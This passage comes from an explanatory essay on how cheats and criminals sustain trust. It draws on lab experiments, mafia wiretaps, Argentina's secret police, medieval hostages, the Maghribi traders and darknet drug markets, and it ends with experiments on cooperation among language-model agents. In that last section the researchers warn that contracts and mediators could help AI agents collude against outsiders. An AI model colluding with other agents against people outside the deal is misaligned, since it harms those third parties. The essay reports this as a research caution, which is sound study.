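| Second movers who matched a 6 | 41.7% | 44.7% | 73.9% |
| Second movers who undercut a 6 | 40.3% | 43.9% | 25.1% |
| Pairs who both reported a 6 | 9.0% | 11.7% | 38.8% |
| Pairs in which the second mover undercut | 37.4% | 38.8% | 31.2% |

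Public records more than tripled the share of pairs who reached the best joint outcome. They reduced the overall betrayal rate much less, to nearly a third of pairs. That overall rate understates their effect, because first movers in that condition offered a 6 more often and so gave their partners more to steal. Among second movers who faced a 6, the betrayal rate fell from over 40% to 25%.

The first movers with less information may have been too cautious. If 41.7% of second movers match a 6, reporting one earns 0.417 × 6 = 2.5 units on average. That is less than the 4.4 units it earns with public records, but more than the 2 units from staying out. Yet only about a quarter of first movers in the two conditions with private histories reported a 6. The others may have had good reasons not to, since those who did could have been the ones with promising partners.

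Knowing a partner's shape made no detectable difference by itself. At the rates in the table, a given pair of group members would have worked together only about four times in 30 rounds, so each had little chance to learn about the other or punish a betrayal. Public records let every potential partner react to what someone had done in the previous round.

They did this even though the records were crude. Students could not see who had worked with whom, so a reported 5 might have been a betrayal, an honest match or a first mover's opening offer. A 6 was much more informative, because nobody could undercut a partner by reporting one. A student with a string of sixes was either unusually lucky or willing to lie without taking a partner's share.

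All three conditions gave students some information, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without any. In another experiment, based on the standard trust game, Feltovich found that letting people observe their partner's previous decision increased cooperation substantially, while a message from the partner had little effect. Even a short private history may therefore increase cooperation compared with no information, though Feltovich's players did not have to cheat anybody to cooperate.

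### Were the groups comparable?

By chance, the students in the public condition differed from the others. About 36% of them had taken part in more than five earlier experiments, compared with 11% and 5% in the other two conditions. They also seemed less honest. Before the villain's dilemma, every student had rolled a die ten times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5, but the reported average was 4.49 in the public condition and about 3.9 in the other two.

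Andrighetto and colleagues argue that this imbalance can't explain their result. Students who lied more when alone were also more likely to betray a partner, so the imbalance should have produced the most betrayal in the public condition, which instead had the least. This is a fair point about dishonesty, but experience had the opposite effect: experienced students were about 8.5 percentage points less likely to betray.

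The stronger evidence is that betrayal was still 13 percentage points lower with public records than with private histories and shapes after the researchers adjusted for experience, dishonesty when alone and other traits. They also got the same results after dropping the eight public-record groups whose members had lied most when alone.

The first round is also a useful check, because nobody had a record yet. Pairs in the public condition already reached the best outcome 17.6% of the time, compared with 5.9% and 4.2% in the other two conditions. Perhaps they expected others to see their reports soon, or were more practised at experiments. But betrayal in that round was, if anything, higher in the public condition, at 45%. Over all 30 rounds it averaged 31% there, while in the other two conditions the average was within a few points of the first-round rate. This pattern is easier to explain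 by the records than by differences between the participants.

### Did the worst liars make the worst partners?

The solo die rolls also allowed a test of the villain's paradox. Students who had reported higher numbers when alone were no more likely to enter the villain's dilemma, but once in it they were more likely to betray their partners. Each extra point in a student's average solo report was associated with a 5.6 percentage point increase in the chance of betrayal. By that estimate, someone who always claimed a 6 would be about 14 percentage points more likely to betray than someone whose reports averaged 3.5, the average expected from honest reporting.

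So the paradox held in a mild form, with no effect in Rome as large as the drop in the invented example of the bank. The lack of a link between dishonesty and joining is only weak evidence against the paradox. Students chose to enter in over 86% of their decisions, which left little variation to explain, and entering a game that an experimenter has set up hardly amounts to admitting dishonesty.

A second measure of dishonesty didn't predict betrayal. Half the students had a chance to send another student a false message that would cost the receiver money, and 37% did so. Each of them sent only one message, so this measure was much noisier than ten die rolls. It may therefore have missed a link between cheating a person, rather than an experimenter, and being a bad partner.

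It is less clear whether working in pairs made people more dishonest. The solo reports implied that about 54% of the students were entirely honest, yet students stayed out of the villain's dilemma in only 13.5% of their decisions. Second movers with private histories did report fewer sixes than they had alone, but this doesn't mean they had become more honest, because a second mover who betrays a partner's 6 reports a 5, and one whose partner reports a 2 can earn nothing by claiming a 6.

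### Experiments with hostages

In the usual experiment on hostages, each of two players first decides whether to deposit a sum that they will lose if they defect. Each then learns what the other decided, and they play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested a game-theoretic model of hostage posting in several experiments. The results supported the model's prediction that people will cooperate when hostages make cooperation individually rational and the threats behind it credible. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) reported further experiments with the prisoner's dilemma.

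Raub and Keren also found support for *maximin* strategies, in which a player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the venture game, if such a player plans to share, the worst that can happen is that she loses €1. A bond that goes to someone else when her partner betrays her doesn't change that, even if it is large enough to deter any selfish partner. She will enter only if a betrayal would bring her at least €5.50 in compensation, which would leave her with the €4.50 she could have had by staying out.

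This may help to explain why hostages that compensate the victim have a strong effect on trust and cooperation, a pattern Raub reports from several experiments, including his own with Keren. If people trusted their partners to follow their own interests, a bond large enough to make cheating unprofitable would suffice, and it would hardly matter who received the money. Raub also mentions that a player may see a partner's hostage as a kind gesture and want to return the kindness, in which case even a bond too small to deter cheating could encourage trust.

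### Does it matter who proposed the hostage?

Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, studied what people infer from a hostage. They gave 198 Japanese students a real newspaper article about a musical instrument maker that had recalled 1,073 electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. The students then read that the company had accepted inspections by an outside committee and promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception. Half read that the company had volunteered this, and half that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it.

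In both stories the committee found nothing wrong and disbanded. The company had therefore behaved equally well in each, and no longer had anything at stake. But students rated the company 3.81 on a five-point scale of honesty and concern for customers when it had volunteered, and 2.77 when others had pushed it. They also thought the company that had volunteered was less likely to cause another incident.

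The researchers couldn't tell from this whether volunteering a hostage had raised trust or giving in to pressure had lowered it. So they ran a second experiment with 313 students, about a restaurant chain that had used chicken from Thailand during a bird flu outbreak, and added a version in which the company posted no hostage. Volunteering a hostage raised students' opinion of the company's motives well above that baseline, while posting one that others had demanded made no significant difference.

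This fits the distinction between binding and signalling. A company that expects to pass inspections risks little by inviting them, while one with something to hide could lose its factory, so the offer is evidence that the company expects to pass. Accepting compulsory inspections gives no such evidence. They can still make a company behave while they last, but Nakayachi and Watabe's stories deliberately removed that effect by ending the inspections. Their students mostly rated companies on paper, although in a third experiment voluntary hostages changed what participants did when their own interests were at stake.

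### Informing as punishment

The threat to inform on a cheat depends on victims being willing to carry it out at their own expense. A price-fixing experiment that Maria Bigoni, Giancarlo Spagnolo and two colleagues published in 2015 suggests that some people are. In a passage that Gambetta and Przepiorka quote, the researchers say that players used reports to the authorities as "a costly punishment to discipline cartel deviation".

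Leniency can break up some cartels and help hold others together, so its effect is hard to measure. An authority that counted reports would see the cartels that broke up but miss those that the threat of a report had preserved.

### What students playing for small sums cannot show

The stakes in Bologna were even smaller than the stated amounts, because only one round in each part counted towards a student's earnings. In a part with nine rounds, a guard who took an extra €2 could expect to gain about 22 cents, and a victim who paid 50 cents to punish him could expect to lose about 6 cents. Many people who would spend 6 cents on revenge wouldn't risk their job for it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a credible penalty changes behaviour than that real victims would impose one.

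Criminals also differ from students because they have chosen crime, often after failing or refusing to do something else. The villain's paradox is about people who make that choice, whereas a student who signs up for an experiment and lies about a die roll has broken a rule that the experimenter more or less invited everyone to break.

Like the venture game, the villain's dilemma leaves out the danger of approaching the wrong person, which may be what stops most bank cashiers from seeking an accomplice. A student in Rome who wanted an accomplice and failed to find one still collected 2 units, and no honest member of the group could call the police.

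The hawk label was unusually good compromising information. The computer guaranteed that it was true, nobody could copy it or use it after the session, and the penalty always followed when a partner asked for it. Outside the laboratory, evidence may be forged or out of date, and an enforcer may ignore it. The label also came from what students had done before they knew the label would matter. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that they did not test Schelling's original case, in which someone commits an offence on purpose to give a partner a hold over him.

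Displayed incompetence seems to have received even less attention. Andrighetto and colleagues call it understudied, and neither they nor Gambetta and Przepiorka tested it. Experimenters could easily test part of it by running the venture game with some guards who get only €5.50 by taking everything, telling those guards' partners, and seeing whether the partners trust them more. The remedy also depends on people believing a display of incompetence that a skilled player could fake, which would be harder to test.

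## Observation: criminal groups, secret police, merchants and illegal online markets

Mafia bosses, dictators and merchants have relied on these remedies with far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Researchers study these cases using wiretaps, personnel files, old letters and online reviews. Nobody assigned the remedies at random, so every case has more than one possible explanation.

The records also leave out most failures. Suppose 100 pairs of thieves exchange compromising information, and 60 are still together a year later. Another 100 pairs exchange nothing, and only 20 last. Police who start tapping phones at the end of the year will find 80 working pairs, three quarters of which exchanged information. They would find the same if 300 pairs had exchanged information, 100 had not, and a fifth of each group had lasted. The exchange tripled a pair's chance of staying together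 in the first case and had no effect in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the police would need to know how many pairs of each kind had split up. They also miss pairs who never attract attention, some of whom may be the most loyal.

### Shared guilt in two mafia groups

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, tested whether knowledge of each other's violence works as a hostage among real criminals. They used phone calls that Italian police had tapped in two investigations, one of a clan of the Camorra (the Neapolitan mafia) and one of a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. According to Campana's RCMP article, the data cover about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 contacts among 22 members of the Russian group.

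Campana and Varese recorded who spoke to whom, how often and about what. They looked at whether shared knowledge of violence and kinship might bind a pair of members. Two members who had discussed violent acts each knew something that could send the other to prison, and the group knew where to find the families of members who were related to the boss or to each other.

In both groups, members who had shared information about violence were in contact more often. Relatives were also in contact more often, but the link with violence was stronger, even in the Camorra clan, which was built around a family. Because one talkative member can appear in dozens of pairs, Campana and Varese repeatedly shuffled the members' identities and checked whether the real pattern was stronger than the shuffled ones. This guards against chance, but something else could still explain both the calls and the sharing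 of information.

Members who shared information about violence may already have been close friends who called each other every day and discussed everything, including murders. Campana and Varese partly answer this objection by showing that these members also worked together more on tasks that didn't require violence, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, and on money laundering in new territories, where violence would have done harm. So they weren't in touch only because they were planning violence together. They may still have trusted each other before they talked about violence, and a count of calls over the whole period can't show which came first.

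The finding that violence binds members more strongly than kinship is less secure than the finding that both matter, even though the two groups gave the same result. Relatives can talk in person, so tapped phones undercount their dealings, and this would happen in both groups. Conversations about violence entered the data only when members had them by phone.

Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) quotes a passage in which Campana and Varese describe how a Camorra boss had his men commit murders. They all shot at the same time, and everyone had to fire at least once, so that each could incriminate the others. This is close to Schelling's idea of committing an offence in front of a partner, which the experimenters in Bologna didn't test. But using several gunmen also makes a death more certain, and a man may find it easier to shoot if he can't tell whose bullet killed.

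Campana suggests two ways for the police to weaken such bonds. They can offer plea bargains, which make a past crime less damaging to the person who committed it. They can also seize drugs at random without announcing it. A trafficker who loses a shipment this way can't easily prove that he didn't steal it, so his partners may punish him for an honest loss.

### People as hostages

Mafia groups can also punish a member through his family. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso, lost eight relatives, including two sons and a brother, in the mafia war of 1982 to 1984, although none had any role in the mafia. After he became a state witness, the mafia killed more of his relatives. Once a group has killed a man's sons, it can no longer threaten to kill them if he talks. Witness protection also weakens such threats by moving relatives to a secret address under new names.

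Cocaine traffickers sometimes use hostages in the older sense. A supplier who ships on credit can't sue for his money, so he may hold one of the buyer's associates until the buyer pays. Prosecutors and journalists have described such arrangements between South American suppliers and European buyers. These sources are more likely to hear of a deal that ended in a killing than of one in which the hostage was released as agreed, and nobody has counted similar deals made without hostages, so it is hard to say how much the hostages help. Campana writes that where the police are effective, mafiosi tend not to hold people and instead rely on knowing where a man's relatives live.

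The giving of hostages is better documented for the Middle Ages. *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), by the historian Adam Kosto, traces the practice in Europe and the Mediterranean from late antiquity to the Hundred Years War. One party usually gave a hostage to another to guarantee a treaty, a surrender or a debt. Kosto finds that people often broke these agreements but the holders rarely executed the hostages.

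The holder of a medieval hostage could keep him for years, which hurt the family even if nobody harmed him. The threat of execution alone would have been a weak bond if holders rarely carried it out. In the venture game, a bond that the holder seizes after only one betrayal in ten has to be worth €20 to prevent a theft that gains €2.

Hostages failed for different reasons. In 1212 Welsh rulers rebelled against King John of England even though he held hostages from them, and he carried out his threat by hanging 28 of the hostages at Nottingham. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, gave two of his sons as hostages in exchange for his release and promised to surrender Burgundy. He then repudiated the treaty and kept Burgundy, and the boys spent about four years in Spain. Francis presumably valued his sons, but he may have valued Burgundy more, or doubted that Charles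 would harm two princes.

A human hostage can run away. When the English released King John II of France in 1360, his son Louis was among the hostages for the ransom. Louis left in 1363 and refused to return. John went back to London himself and died there the following year, so his sense of honour may have influenced him more than the hostage did.

Chroniclers had more reason to write about a hanging or an escape than about a hostage who came home after an uneventful year, so Kosto's sources may make hostages look less reliable than they were. Police files on gangs that lasted may have the opposite bias and exaggerate how reliable shared guilt is.

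### Incompetent mafiosi

Gambetta's example of displayed incompetence was the mafioso whose ignorance of drug dealing reassures the dealers he protects. Active mafiosi seldom talk to researchers, as Gambetta has noted, so most accounts of what they can and can't do come from people who left the mafia or were caught by the police.

A simpler explanation is that mafiosi specialize. Someone who has spent twenty years settling disputes and frightening people has had little time to learn another trade, whether or not his ignorance reassures anyone. Bosses' jokes about their own stupidity fit Gambetta's account better, because a man with nothing to gain from looking stupid would have no reason to advertise it. But jokes take little effort, and a boss may just be modest in company.

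A researcher could separate the two explanations by testing whether mafiosi who protect a business know more or less about running it than mafiosi who don't. Mafiosi don't always keep out of business. In the groups Campana and Varese studied, members discussed both protection and investment in legal and illegal businesses. An investor doesn't need to know how to run the company, but he is harder to regard as a neutral outsider.

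### Underachievers in Argentina's secret police

The data on secret policemen is much better. Intelligence Battalion 601 organized the surveillance, kidnapping and disappearance of thousands of people under Argentina's last dictatorship. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel matched a government list of the battalion's members to the career records of 4,287 army officers who had graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, and found that 152 of these officers had served in the battalion.

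Officers who had done badly at the academy were more likely to join the battalion. An average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in it if he had finished at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had finished at the bottom. A rough calculation from the regression suggests that about two thirds of the members came from the bottom half of their class.

One explanation, from Egorov and Sonin's model of the vizier, is that rulers choose mediocre agents because talented ones are more dangerous. Scharpf and Gläßel instead focus on why a mediocre officer would want the job. The army promoted officers or made them retire, and those with poor grades seldom got the advanced training that led to high rank. Secret police work was unpleasant and carried a stigma, so officers with good prospects had little reason to do it, but those with bad prospects could use it to show their commitment.

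The records support each step of this argument. Officers with poor grades were less likely to receive advanced training and more likely to leave the army early. Scharpf and Gläßel found that battalion members served 16 months longer on average than officers of similar academic rank from the same cohorts, and tended to retire at a higher military rank. This doesn't prove that the battalion saved their careers, since the officers who joined may have been more ambitious or better at pleasing superiors than others with the same grades.

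Some regimes may also want underachievers. Scharpf and Gläßel quote an officer of the Greek military police who said, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." The evidence from Argentina is less direct. Officers could ask to join the battalion, and the army's general staff decided whom to accept. The data show who served but not who applied, so the Argentine regime might have turned down able applicants or had very few.

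Scharpf and Gläßel call this the hardest part of their argument to test. They looked at where new members were assigned. Leaders were more likely to put those with poor grades in the department that carried out kidnappings and killings, work that Scharpf and Gläßel say required the most loyalty. But an employer who cared only about skill might do the same, keeping the better graduates for analysis and administration. Grades did not predict promotion within the battalion. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that superiors favoured subordinates who wouldn't compete with them, but with so few members, a real effect of grades could easily have gone undetected.

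The evidence for career pressure is therefore fairly strong, but there is only weak evidence that these men were unable to betray the regime. Academy rank depended mostly on academic work and military leadership, and partly on athletics and discipline. A poor student could still have friends in the right regiments, and they would help him more in a coup than good marks would. His poor prospects would give him a reason to stay loyal only because the army could reward him later, as with Gambetta's Italian professors.

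Both mechanisms may have operated at once, since low ability can make a man less dangerous and also ruin his prospects. Testing this would require knowing which officers betrayed the regime, and Scharpf and Gläßel have no measure of this. One member of the battalion, an informant for the American embassy, told it in 1979 that the battalion did not consist of the "best men", so serving there didn't keep everyone quiet. *The secret police playbook* reports that Scharpf and Gläßel have since written a book that adds case studies of Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia, which should help to show whether Argentina was typical.

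### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders are the best-known and most disputed historical case of reputation sustaining cooperation. They were Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who would sell them and send back the proceeds. The agent could easily report a lower price than he had received.

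In works published from 1989 onward, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members hired each other as agents, and if one of them cheated, all the others refused to employ him until he made amends. Anyone who cheated a known cheat kept his good name, which resembles the standing rule in the theory of indirect reciprocity. In one of Greif's examples, news spread in 1055 that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

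Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that the Maghribis used courts and other formal legal means to enforce agreements, and that they went into business with outsiders, which a closed coalition would have discouraged. In their view, none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed.

Greif replied in the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, with counts from hundreds of documents. He concluded that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their overseas agents. He said that most of the court cases Edwards and Ogilvie had cited involved compulsory legal procedures that had nothing to do with agents. He also accused them of relying on unrepresentative examples and misreading their sources.

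More letters would help only up to a point, because effective threats rarely have to be carried out and so leave few records. If every agent knew that a court would make him repay what he stole and also fine him, few would steal and merchants would rarely sue. Historians would find hardly any lawsuits, as they would if the courts were useless. Similarly, a coalition that everyone feared might never have had to expel anybody, so a shortage of clear expulsions is only weak evidence against such a coalition.

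Lawsuits and reputation can also depend on each other. Other merchants learn from a lawsuit who is accused of what, and an agent may settle privately because he fears both the judge and the gossip. Letters in which merchants worry about their good name don't show which remedy kept agents honest, since merchants in countries with excellent courts worry about it too. The disagreement is over whether traders who had lost nothing themselves would turn down a useful agent to punish him for cheating someone else. A good test would take traders who heard the same news and compare their dealings within one court's reach with their dealings across a border, where its judgments couldn't be enforced.

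Greif's counts make it unlikely that merchants routinely relied on lawsuits to control their agents. But they don't show that an organized coalition controlled the agents instead, because a merchant might have just stopped employing an agent who cheated him and told his friends.

### Ratings in markets without courts

People who buy drugs on the internet can't take a dishonest seller to court. They trade on *cryptomarkets*, websites that people can reach only with encryption software that hides their identity and location. Sellers post offers, and buyers rate the sellers after the purchase. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, used transactions from such a market to test whether reputation can sustain trade without legal support. Sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than those with bad ratings or none.

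According to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, established sellers with high ratings charge 20% more than those with low ratings. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017) studied 1.5 million drug sales and found that sellers who received bad ratings later sold less.

A seller therefore has something to lose by cheating. Suppose he takes in $1,200 a week with a high rating but would get $1,000 for the same drugs with a low one. If he keeps his customers' money one week and sends nothing, he might save $600 worth of drugs. But if his rating then fell, he would lose $200 a week to lower prices, which would cancel out the gain in three weeks even if he sold the same amount as before.

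This calculation attributes the higher price to trust, but the price may partly reflect better drugs, which also earn better ratings. If better drugs cost the seller more to supply, the higher price overstates the value of his reputation. In *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade*, Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie cite a meta-analysis in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. Even without a price effect, a trusted seller might benefit from his reputation by keeping his prices down and selling more.

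The ratings look suspiciously good. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports an analysis by Nicolas Christin of 184,804 pieces of feedback on Silk Road, an early cryptomarket. Buyers gave four or five stars 97.8% of the time and one or two stars only 1.4% of the time. The threat of bad ratings may have kept almost everyone honest, but *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* also found that sellers with low ratings were more likely to leave the market, so the sellers who accumulate most of the reviews are the ones buyers liked. Some of those who left may have come back under new names, and their old victims could not have known.

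Sellers can also write their own reviews. *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online* (Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings, 2016) studies forums for stolen credit card data, where buyers pay first and typically wait a day or two for delivery. Some cheats, whom traders call "rippers", open extra accounts to praise themselves or complain about competitors. Forums respond by appointing moderators, and some accept feedback only from people who have already spent time there. This makes fake reviews harder to post, but not impossible.

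Many markets offer a second safeguard, *escrow*, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. But Contexts' *are you holding?* describes a study by Filippo Andrei and colleagues in which escrow appeared to lower trust in online drug trades. One possible reason is that well-known sellers can persuade buyers to pay them directly, so using escrow suggests that a seller can't. Buyers may also distrust whoever is holding the money.

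### Trust on Telegram

Some cybercriminals have moved from forums to the messaging service Telegram, where joining a group is easier but keeping a lasting reputation is harder. Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram’s Cybercrime Economy*, collected 1,116,071 messages from 167 Telegram groups and channels. Two researchers developed categories by hand, and the team then used a language model to label each message.

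One study found 11 ways in which sellers and administrators on illegal online markets try to appear trustworthy, compared with 28 that earlier researchers had found on forums. Offers of customer support, proof of delivery and automated payment were common. Reports of scams were rare, although a market needs them to give cheats a bad reputation.

A cheat could easily fake many of the signals. One user vouched for a channel's owner by claiming to have earned 3,000 within five minutes of meeting him. Another called a rival seller a notorious scammer and recommended somebody else in the same message. An honest customer could have written either message, but so could the seller who benefits from it.

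If these signals are a response to the risk of being cheated, they should be more common where people pay for things. Ricaldi and colleagues classified a small sample of messages by hand and found that those offering something for sale contained an average of 0.70 signals, compared with 0.09 in those giving it away. They also simulated users who visited several communities and read the latest messages. For each community, the table compares the share of sampled messages that offered something for sale with the signals that a simulated user met.

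| Type of community | Messages offering something for sale | Average signals per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 82% | 7.43 |
| Personal data | 68% | 5.99 |
| Cyberattacks | 52% | 3.56 |
| Digital piracy | 2% | 3.68 |
| Tutorials | 4% | 1.16 |

The pattern is roughly as expected, except that piracy communities, which sell hardly anything, displayed about as many signals as communities selling cyberattacks. Automated bots were the most common signal in piracy communities, and they may be there for convenience. Even the difference between paid and free offers has a more ordinary explanation, since sellers write advertisements, and advertisements promise good service.

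The totals also make vouching look common across the public cyberattack communities, though more than 99% of it came from a single community. Ricaldi and colleagues say they can't tell whether any of the signals work, because they would need to know which buyers received what they paid for, and those buyers may have settled the matter in private messages.

Some online criminals who seem to trust anonymous strangers may actually know them. For *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), Jonathan Lusthaus spent seven years interviewing 238 people, including police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals. Nicknames with a good reputation mattered a great deal, but he found many cybercriminals also knew their partners in person. Knowing a partner's name and address gives a criminal a hold over them that no rating system provides. However, criminals who meet their accomplices may be easier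 for the police to find, so they could be overrepresented among those known to interviewers and detectives.

### Exit scams

A good rating protects buyers only while the seller cares about future sales. If he decides to retire, he can take as many orders as possible, keep the money and disappear, which traders call an *exit scam*. The better his rating, the more people will pay him before he disappears. This is the last-round problem in repeated games, except that only the seller knows which round is the last.

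Escrow protects buyers from individual sellers, but it also collects their money in one place, where the market's operators can steal it. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, the leading cryptomarket at the time, shut the site and vanished with their customers' bitcoin, which press reports valued at about $12 million.

Market operators can be tempted to steal the payments they hold. Suppose a market charges a 4% commission and holds each payment for two weeks. The operators then hold two weeks of sales, which equals 50 weeks of commission. If they expect the market to last less than another 50 weeks, they will earn more by stealing the money. Cryptomarkets rarely survive much longer than a year, and every police raid gives the remaining operators a reason to expect an earlier end.

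Bhaskar and colleagues found no sign that the theft, despite its scale, drove people away from online drug markets. New sites replaced Evolution, as they had replaced sites the police had closed, and the trade continued to grow. Buyers who spread their purchases over time would have lost only what they had in escrow that week, and an established seller could try to take his customers with him to the next site. Some traders may have given up for good, but in a growing market the newcomers would have hidden their departure.

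## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can test how a rule affects cooperation by running experiments on software agents built from *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a game to a model in words, ask it for a move, and repeat this thousands of times with one rule changed. Historians can't rerun the Maghribi trade without courts to see whether the agents would still have been honest. The experiments also matter in their own right, because companies have started to use language-model agents to write sales listings, negotiate and trade.

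Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several remedies on the same agents. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. A prompt told each agent to maximize its own points. The agents played four games in which selfish players end up worse off than if they had all cooperated:

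- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.
- In the *public goods game*, three players each keep a point or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of her own contribution.
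- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If they both cooperate, each gets 10 points. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

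When the agents played each game once, with no remedy, the five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time. These results are poor evidence of how trustworthy the models are, because the agents were told to collect as many points as possible, and defecting was the right way to do that. The experiment tests whether a remedy can make agents with selfish instructions cooperate.

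Two of the remedies were repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same agents met again with 80% probability after each round and could see their last three rounds. That probability is high enough for selfish players to cooperate in all four games. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in its last three. The researchers tried a simple record and a fuller one, which also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The fuller record lets an agent tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one, as the standing rule requires.

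### A contract and a mediator

The third remedy was a *contract*, under which players pay each other according to what they do. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that whoever defects pays the other 2 points. The table shows what you would earn.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **You defect** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

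You now do better by cooperating, whatever your partner does. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect. The payment works like a bond that goes to the victim, so it compensates the victim as well as binding you.

The fourth remedy was a *mediator*, a program that plays for anyone who delegates a move to it. Everyone knows its plan in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Your points are then as follows:

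| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates alone | Partner defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **You cooperate alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect alone** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns you less than defecting, and it earns you more if your partner delegates too. This depends on the mediator's plan, though. One mediator in the paper's sample prompts cooperates for anyone who delegates, even if the other player doesn't. If your partner used that mediator, you could defect and collect 3 points.

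The agents had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, and all of them voted on the proposals. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. Most proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. The weaker models made some bad proposals, but these did limited damage because the players needed only one good proposal to vote for.

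### Which remedies worked

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, on a scale from 0% if everybody defected to 100% if everybody cooperated. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
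| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% |

Contracts and mediators did best on average, but repetition beat both in the trust game. Contracts beat everything else by a wide margin only in the public goods game, where each agent dealt with two others at once. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so they rely on averages over many combinations.

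They also proved that, in principle, every one of these remedies can support full cooperation among selfish players. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under each remedy, so the differences in the table come from how well the agents found and kept to the better equilibrium. A contract makes this easy because an agent that has signed a good one can work out its best move without guessing what its partner will do.

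The experimenters' software also collected every payment due under a contract, a large advantage that the cashier and her colleague lack. No mediator could change its plan or steal the money, as the operators of Evolution did. The two most successful remedies therefore assume a perfectly reliable enforcer, which mutually distrustful parties usually can't find. Repetition needs no enforcer, so its 58.7% is arguably more impressive.

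A contract can also be a bad deal for someone who signs it. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. Contracts only move points between players, so some agents profited at others' expense. But Claude's results varied greatly between runs. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that remedies like these could help agents collude against outsiders, as the cashier and her colleague would collude against the bank.

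### Why reputation did badly

Reputation was the weakest remedy, even though the agents could see how their partners had behaved. They punished bad behaviour reliably, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They were much worse at rewarding good behaviour, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. However, partners had no record only in the first round, so cooperation may have declined over time for other reasons.

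In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the agents' average earnings also fell from 1.54 points per round to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. In theory, earnings should have risen, because a good reputation is more valuable when another round is more likely. This suggests that the agents were not weighing future losses against present gains in the way the theory assumes.

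Another possible cause is that a few defectors can undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing, as Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of bad apples predicts. The simple record also shares a weakness with image scoring, which is that an agent damages its own record by punishing a defector.

Agents did slightly worse with the fuller records, which should have solved this problem. The evidence that extra detail is harmful is fairly weak. Nearly two thirds of the difference between the averages comes from the trust game, and in the prisoner's dilemma the fuller record did better in two of the five combinations of settings tested. A safer conclusion is that the agents failed to benefit from information that theorists consider valuable.

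### What happens when unsuccessful agents disappear

People who use these agents might gradually abandon the ones that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that started with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grew or shrank according to what it earned against the current mix.

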